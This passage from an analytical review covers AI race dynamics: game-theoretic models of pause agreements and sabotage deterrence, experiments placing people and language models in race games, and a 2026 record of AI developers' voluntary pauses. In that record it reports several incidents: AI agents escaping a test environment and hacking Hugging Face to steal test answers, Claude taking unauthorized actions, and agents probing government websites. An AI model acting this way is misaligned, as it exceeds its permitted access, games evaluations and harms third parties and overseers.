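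Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start because the countries would need a window of 13.8 months. The agreement also fails sooner if the leader takes longer to restart its programme, at month 14.8 with a one-month delay and month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

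If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would also fail at month 10.9. In this model, a pause that also froze each country's stock of compute would therefore prevent this failure, but inspectors would have to check for hidden chips as well as hidden research.

The countries can also agree to do equal amounts of safety research. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this reduces the remaining probability of catastrophe by 32 per cent. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10 per cent assumed in the game, which lowers it to 6.8 per cent. The payoff from restraint is then 2.6, so a breakout is less tempting and the countries will pay for more monitoring. They need a window of only 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring. These results give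 only a rough idea of the effect, because they apply a percentage from a simulation to a number that Gan chose.

### When the rivals are more equal

A follower that relies on its own research is harder to restrain than one that relies on copying, even when both are six months behind the leader.

| Follower's source of progress | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
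| 81% diffusion | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% diffusion | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% diffusion | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Own research only, at the leader's pace | 6.0 | Never starts |
| Own research only, with compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 | Never starts |

This complicates the case for secrecy. Less diffusion gives the leader more time if the follower's own research doesn't change, but less time if the follower responds by doing the research it used to copy. Cheaper monitoring matters most in this situation. At half the cost, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, so even a follower with as much compute as the leader could join an agreement.

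Two countries with equal capability have no such window, because any secret advance immediately puts one of them ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to count as decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it is six months, the agreement never starts.

In the main example, each country also gets half of the strategic control after a contested race. A leader would probably expect more than half, which leaves the follower with less reason to cooperate. If the leader's share is 55 per cent, the agreement fails at month 10.8.

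### What the dates depend on

In Gan's game, a breakout succeeds when the follower passes the frozen leader. But in the takeoff model on which the game is built, a follower that cheats from the first day still doesn't finish first, because the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and completes its takeoff in month 39.6. The agreement clock therefore matters if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if a government could use it for military advantage. If only finishing first counts, the follower has no way to achieve a decisive breakout, although the leader might.

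The game also assumes lower probabilities of catastrophe than the takeoff model, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in one. At that level the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement is then sustainable only until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe in a race to 28 per cent, the threat is credible at once, but restraint is worth so little that the agreement fails at month 0.1. The 18.9 months therefore depend on a level of danger high enough to make restraint worthwhile but low enough to make the threat credible.

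The length of takeoff has little effect on when the agreement fails. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the agreement would fail at month 19.1. The window shrinks in every variant Gan tries, so that finding is much more reliable than any of the dates. Mutual racing also remains stable in every variant, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too. Gan doesn't model false alarms, which could make agreement harder, or repeated renewals, which could make it easier.

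### Which game the governments are playing

Gan assumes that each country faces a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would face one. In their model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend on the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain they are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think losing control of it would be.

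If both states think that cost is high enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both think it is low, they race. Between these extremes, they play an assurance game, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to. The states can also be in unequal positions, where the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A treaty that reassures both sides could solve the assurance game, but it would not stop the laggard in the unequal case.

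Racing is most likely when the states are nearly level, which agrees with Gan's finding that near equals have the least time to respond to a breakout. Pausing is easier if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if the states are moderately unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because more people fear losing control. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. But the model depends on what governments believe, which this evidence does not measure directly.

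### Knowing the rival's capability

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing teams, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between safety and speed but add luck. If one of two states is ahead by an amount x, after subtracting what each gives up for safety, its probability of winning is

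1 / (1 + e^(−Dx))

D is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 per cent of the time if D is 5 and 99 per cent of the time if D is 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer if they know each other's capabilities. In the paper's main example, where the states are bitter enemies, openness is safer when D is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. In a decisive race, two states that learn they are close have a strong reason to cut safety. When luck matters more, cutting safety gains them little, so openness does less harm. Openness also shows weak states that they are far behind, whereas under secrecy they may keep taking risks in the hope that their rival is weak too. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about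 public knowledge therefore holds for races in which luck plays little part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, since a country that is behind may still run powerful models. The hazard externality then also applies between countries. Each state receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own precautions, so both take fewer.

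Their historical cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. They argue that this belief drove a risky American build-up, which credible information could have prevented. By their own figures, however, the United States already had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four. The American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the Americans knew they were ahead. Sputnik fits the model better, since a public Soviet success in a close race made the United States hurry. So does South Africa's hidden nuclear programme, which did not set off a race with its rivals.

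Some laggards may be more patient than the one in Roussel and colleagues' unequal case. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In its model, a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

If a treaty's inspectors revealed exactly how close two countries were, and the treaty then collapsed at a decisive stage, the race that followed could be more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements out of their model, so this is a conjecture.

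### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In Gan's model, countries respond to a breakout by restarting their own programmes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should instead threaten to wreck the rival's programme. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would face covert sabotage, followed if necessary by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on its data centres and wider hostilities. They believe this deterrence arises naturally because no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance.

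Threatening sabotage could work where Gan's threat to restart a programme fails. When a race is very dangerous, a rival may not believe that a country would restart its own programme, because doing so would add to a danger they both face. Disabling the rival's data centres does not add a second racing programme, although it may start a war. The country must still discover the breakout in time, and many of the objections concern that requirement.

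Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks has suggested that the line for AI be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, a stage he expects to last for months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this stage might pass too quickly for anyone to respond, and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

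AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its US rivals. A government that watches hardware could miss such an advance, or could mistake chips stockpiled to run a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence, and attack them. Spies who monitor a rival can also steal its methods, which in Gan's model would increase diffusion and shorten the time the leader has to respond.

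MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A delay might not deter a government that expects to win permanent security. This objection is weaker if sabotage supports an agreement instead of replacing one, because a delay of a few months could give the other country time to respond. MIRI would prefer to draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which states can see more easily.

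In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that some measures could make the standoff more stable. Their proposals include better communication between the rivals and building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees promise in deterrence because it would slow both sides, but warns that the arrangement may not last. If AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only missile strikes will be left, and a standoff that depends on them is dangerously unstable.

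Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. If resilience also reduced what the winner of a race could gain, it could do more for restraint than better monitoring. In Gan's example, lowering the value of strategic control from 4 to 2 reduces the payoff from a successful breakout to 1.6, which then equals the payoff from mutual restraint, so neither country would gain by cheating even without monitoring.

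## Experiments, exercises and expert surveys on racing

The formal models of both races assume that racers weigh their payoffs and act on the result. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by putting people, and more recently language models, into artificial races. These experiments show how players respond to incentives the researcher chose, but not whether a company's board or a government's cabinet faces the same incentives or would respond as a volunteer does.

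### A race game played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers to play companies in a technology race. Each round, players choose between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5. Each player earns 1 point for the round if both choose safe development and 2 points if both choose unsafe. If their choices differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

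At the end of the race, a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback is the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 per cent group who played unsafe in a third of the rounds faces a 20 per cent risk. The loser faces no setback but keeps only the few points earned in the rounds.

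The rules imply the following expected points for a player in a nine-round race if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 per cent, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs in the table form an assurance game. But mutual safety is fragile even when constant unsafe play would be ruinous, because players can mix their choices and a single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum, one unsafe round carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raises expected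 earnings from 59 points to about 99.

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. They also expected a separate gambling task to help identify the players who would take risks in the race. The results supported neither prediction.

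Even the fall from 64 to 56 per cent is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first players behaved, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rival's last move mattered more. After a round in which a player had chosen safe development, the player's odds of switching to unsafe development were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. This analysis was exploratory, and part of the increase may be because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In a second analysis that allows for such differences, the increase shrinks to about a third and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

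The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, but this result is significant only if the analysis also includes the player's first choice. After choosing unsafe themselves, players with a lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Unsafe play also puts people ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it.

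Players who match a rival's recklessness behave much as the assurance game suggests. This behavior fits Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms better than Gan's model of developers, who cannot respond to each other. The players' weak response to danger fits less well, since in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a high enough hazard makes permanent racing unstable. With only £2 at stake, players may not have worked out the odds.

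The game also leaves out the hazard externality, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Since every player had a rival, the experiment can't measure how much more recklessly people behave in a race than they would alone.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave this game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared 420 records of a model's play with 340 records from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

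The difference is larger than the averages suggest. Pham and colleagues sorted all the records by similarity in their sequences of moves and found eleven groups. People appeared in every group, while all of Opus 5's records fell into two. Opus 5 played unsafe in almost every low-risk decision and almost no high-risk one, which is roughly the better choice under the payoffs for constant play and quite unlike what people did. Gemini 3 Flash also responded strongly to risk, with unsafe play falling from 100 per cent at the lowest level to 54 per cent at the highest.

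People also did not behave as evolutionary game theory predicts. Pham and colleagues reconstructed a model by Fernández Domingos and Han in which players copy strategies that earn more. With its main settings, the model predicts 99 per cent unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle level and 2 per cent at the highest, but human play hardly changed between the upper two levels. The original researchers could bring the model closer to the data only by assuming that players copy success weakly and often try strategies at random, so the model is a poor guide to how people would respond to a new penalty.

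Changing the description of the company's executive in a language model's instructions from the most cautious version to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitudes to risk measured before the game had almost no relation to how they played. How reckless a simulated race between language models turns out to be can therefore depend heavily on which model the researcher picks and how the prompt describes the executive.

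It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. The larger models may do better, but they did not take this test.

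The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84 to 87 per cent of the time at every group size. These results are a poor test of whether more competitors race harder, as they do in the theoretical models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Adding companies also changed the payoffs for each round and lengthened the prompt, and each combination of language model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

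GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead. The order reversed when its instructions described a risk-loving executive. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because unsafe choices had put the most reckless players in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

### When companies and governments race in one exercise

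Unlike the games described so far, in which every player is a company, the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising has two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort before it learns what the others have chosen, and it can keep some of its moves secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the recollections of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

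The commercial and interstate races rarely stayed separate. In most games, governments raced through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, governments raced each other directly, which often required them to attempt nationalisation. Players on the Chinese government and company teams tended to plan their turns together, although facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with their government too, but they often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation, and were much more likely than Chinese companies to hide their actions from their government.

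Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Late negotiations generally failed because the teams ran out of time. This resembles Gan's finding that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as the response window shrinks, though that finding concerns countries with too little warning rather than players with too few turns left.

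In quite a few games, the side losing the technology race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such sabotage to deter a bid for superintelligence, but in these games the leader had gone ahead anyway. The facilitators also found that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because teams could accumulate cyber power in secret, whereas everyone could see a military build-up.

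In Intelligence Rising, a race between the companies almost always developed when all research was public, which contradicts Gan's result that open publication slows a race. The race probably developed because a team could still win by being first to build and deploy the final system, and a published breakthrough brought several companies close to it at the same time. If the last step to a product is very valuable, sharing the earlier research may not be enough to slow the race.

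Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the exercise so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and the facilitators made cheating harder when players had put more effort into verification. The observation that governments were usually too slow, and the advice to build strong verification, therefore rest partly on the designers' assumptions. Other results came from the players' own choices within the rules, such as their tendency to form national blocs without being told to.

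Most groups had 8 to 12 players. The exercise attracted people who already cared about AI, and at least 39 of the 43 games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. The other groups came mainly from think tanks, universities, training courses, student societies and AI companies. The published breakdown has no separate category for governments. No in-person game took place in China, so the close cooperation between Chinese companies and their government in the games may reflect what mostly Western players believed about China.

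The three facilitators helped design the exercise and wrote the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper describes most patterns with words such as "common" and "usually" instead of counting them. Games lasted less than five hours on average. A real cabinet has months of intelligence reports, divided ministries and voters to consider, so it might be slower to attack or cheat, and it might also find it harder to reach an agreement.

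### How much danger experts see in competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' answers and could change their own. They gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, with an uncertainty range of 12.0 to 21.6 per cent.

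Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The figure therefore can't test Gan's calibration, which concerns much graver failures during a full-speed takeoff.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Only nine respondents worked at a frontier AI company and twelve in government, so the survey mainly reflects the views of people outside the organizations that are racing.

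The survey treated developers and states together, so nobody can divide the 16.6 per cent between the commercial and the interstate race. In the written comments, one expert expected companies to release models they knew were likely to cause serious harm, as car and chemical makers had done with their products. Another thought that commercial pressure might worsen tensions between countries, or the reverse. A third, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, argued that only governance bodies could efficiently defuse the race, particularly between countries.

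With "pragmatic" mitigations in place, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at about 7 per cent, 10 percentage points lower than without them. No other risk fell by much more, and dangerous capabilities and weapons both remained at 12 per cent. This suggests the experts thought the risk from competition was relatively easy to reduce. But the researchers described the mitigations only as cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, so one expert may have had a licensing law in mind and another a treaty with China.

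## The record of voluntary restraint by AI developers

Volunteers who play a race game for £2 lose little by slowing down, but an AI company may lose customers, staff and investors. In 2026 several frontier developers said that AI was advancing too fast, and at least two of them stopped part of their work although no law required it. Their conduct is the best evidence so far on whether competing companies slow down voluntarily. It is much easier to establish what they promised and did than how much this slowed them, because nobody can observe how fast they would otherwise have gone.

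Governments required some of the year's delays. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the US government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays are evidence of government power rather than of voluntary restraint by companies.

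### Offers to slow down together

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the offer as a joint suspension by well-resourced developers in several countries, conditional on effective verification. In practice, both American and Chinese companies would have to take part.

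A company gives up little by making an offer like this while its conditions remain unmet. A company in an assurance game would make it sincerely, because it prefers to slow down if others do. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might also make it, because it expects never to have to keep its word or hopes to speed up once its rivals have stopped. The demand for verification makes sense in both games too, so the offer does not show which one Anthropic thinks it is playing.

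The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. By 29 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It called for US support for international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories didn't want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option to pause later.

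The signatories also wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the staff who signed were not defying their managers.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to one measure without waiting for anyone else. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces stronger ones.

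Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they develop AI. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Limits on speed had to wait for the other companies to agree and for government help with antitrust law.

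*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already told OpenAI's staff he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. He called Amodei's proposal for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Musk and Hassabis supported the aim, but their support did not commit either of them to a particular step.

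Some of this agreement may be in words only. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that endorsing the idea is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways of doing it. Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. A company could accept that definition and continue at its current speed if it believed it was already taking enough time.

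### Pauses that companies made alone

While these offers waited for takers, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work.

| Date of report | Company | What stopped or slipped | What prompted it | Condition the company set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Development and release of the model Astra | Signs of dangerous hacking ability | The right safeguards in place |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of one kind of training; largest planned run still on hold | Hugging Face incident and the signs in Astra | Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour |
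| 1 September | Anthropic | Several weeks of training on unreleased models; new product features | Two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude | Security criteria for each reassigned team |
| 26 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Unexpected actions by its agents on US government websites | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The company's own safety bar |
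| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next models, by at least six weeks | No incident; more time for security and alignment | Satisfaction with progress by January |

In five of the six cases, the company was reacting to something its models had done or might be able to do. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop and make repairs, whatever it thinks about the race. Each company also judges for itself whether it has met the condition it set.

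The delay to Astra is the best evidence that a promise made in advance can bind a company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously slowed work on its own model for this reason. But the delay was short, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the announcement.

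OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI says the new security standards imposed "great cost and delays" on its frontier research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

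Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued throughout the pause. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still felt competitive pressure. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), he describes an "incredible feeling of urgency" to move forward and to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI.

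Anthropic's pause seems to have affected more of its commercial work. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave its pretraining researchers safety work, and stopped developing new product features. Axios concludes that both companies were slowing some things down but neither was stopping.

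OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Two days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

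These pauses qualify the petition's claim that no company can slow down alone. Both companies were able to stop part of their training for a few weeks without waiting for a rival to do the same. Neither tried to keep a slower pace for months, as Amodei's extra year or two would require.

Outsiders also had to take the companies' reasons on trust. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes online commenters who suspected marketing, or wondered whether safety would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. They pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a bad run. The same article reports that OpenAI's growth disappointed its investors. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18 per cent in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. That might have given OpenAI a reason to invent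 an excuse, but it also made a real pause more expensive.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it and five other companies signed the White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Developers monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
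- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from everyone involved.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

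The accord has no penalty and no limit on speed, so it is unlikely to slow the race, as Gan concluded, but it could still improve what happens inside a company. On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives might find such warnings harder to ignore if the people who gave them also reported to an independent committee of the board.

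The signatories and the White House drew different conclusions from the accord. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu says Sacks treated the matter as settled. If companies are responsible for safety, they are free to slow down whenever they think safety requires it, without a new law. The facts partly support this position. ABC News notes that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, Altman said much the same about safety work, and the pauses of August and September didn't need anyone's permission.

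But a company that is free to slow down may still lose by doing so, as in the formal models of the commercial race. Sacks's position is strongest against executives who say that any caution must wait for a law. It is weaker against the petition, whose signatories thought that a company slowing down alone would mostly hand its place to a rival.

The companies' fundraising is mixed evidence of restraint. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

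### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic carried out its promise about evaluators by giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

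OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Admitting evaluators is the best example in the record of one company's restraint spreading to another. OpenAI promised within days to admit evaluators too, and had agreements in place about two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this process a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, so the example is weak evidence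 about whether rivals would match a slowdown.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front of the race to superintelligence, meant to pull others towards better practices, also encourages them to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks his company's record justifies the approach. Recruits may also praise a practice because they believe Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of how much the practice matters.

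In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political writer Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators can restrain a company at all if it admits them by choice. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, arguing that salaries matching those of Anthropic's staff would come from people with a stake in the company, while evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

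Karpf wrote in September, before either company had published its terms. An evaluator who can publish an unwelcome finding has some power even without the authority to stop a training run, which answers part of his objection but not his point about revocation. Karpf's wider complaint is that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do what Anthropic already does, which would favour Anthropic. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions.

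METR has shown that outsiders can learn something about how fast a developer is moving. Anthropic invited it to review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that this finding appeared weeks before the delay. So Anthropic sped up over a year in which it also paused some of its training. It might have sped up more without the pause, but METR's estimate can't show by how much.

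### Anthropic's delay and its rivals' releases

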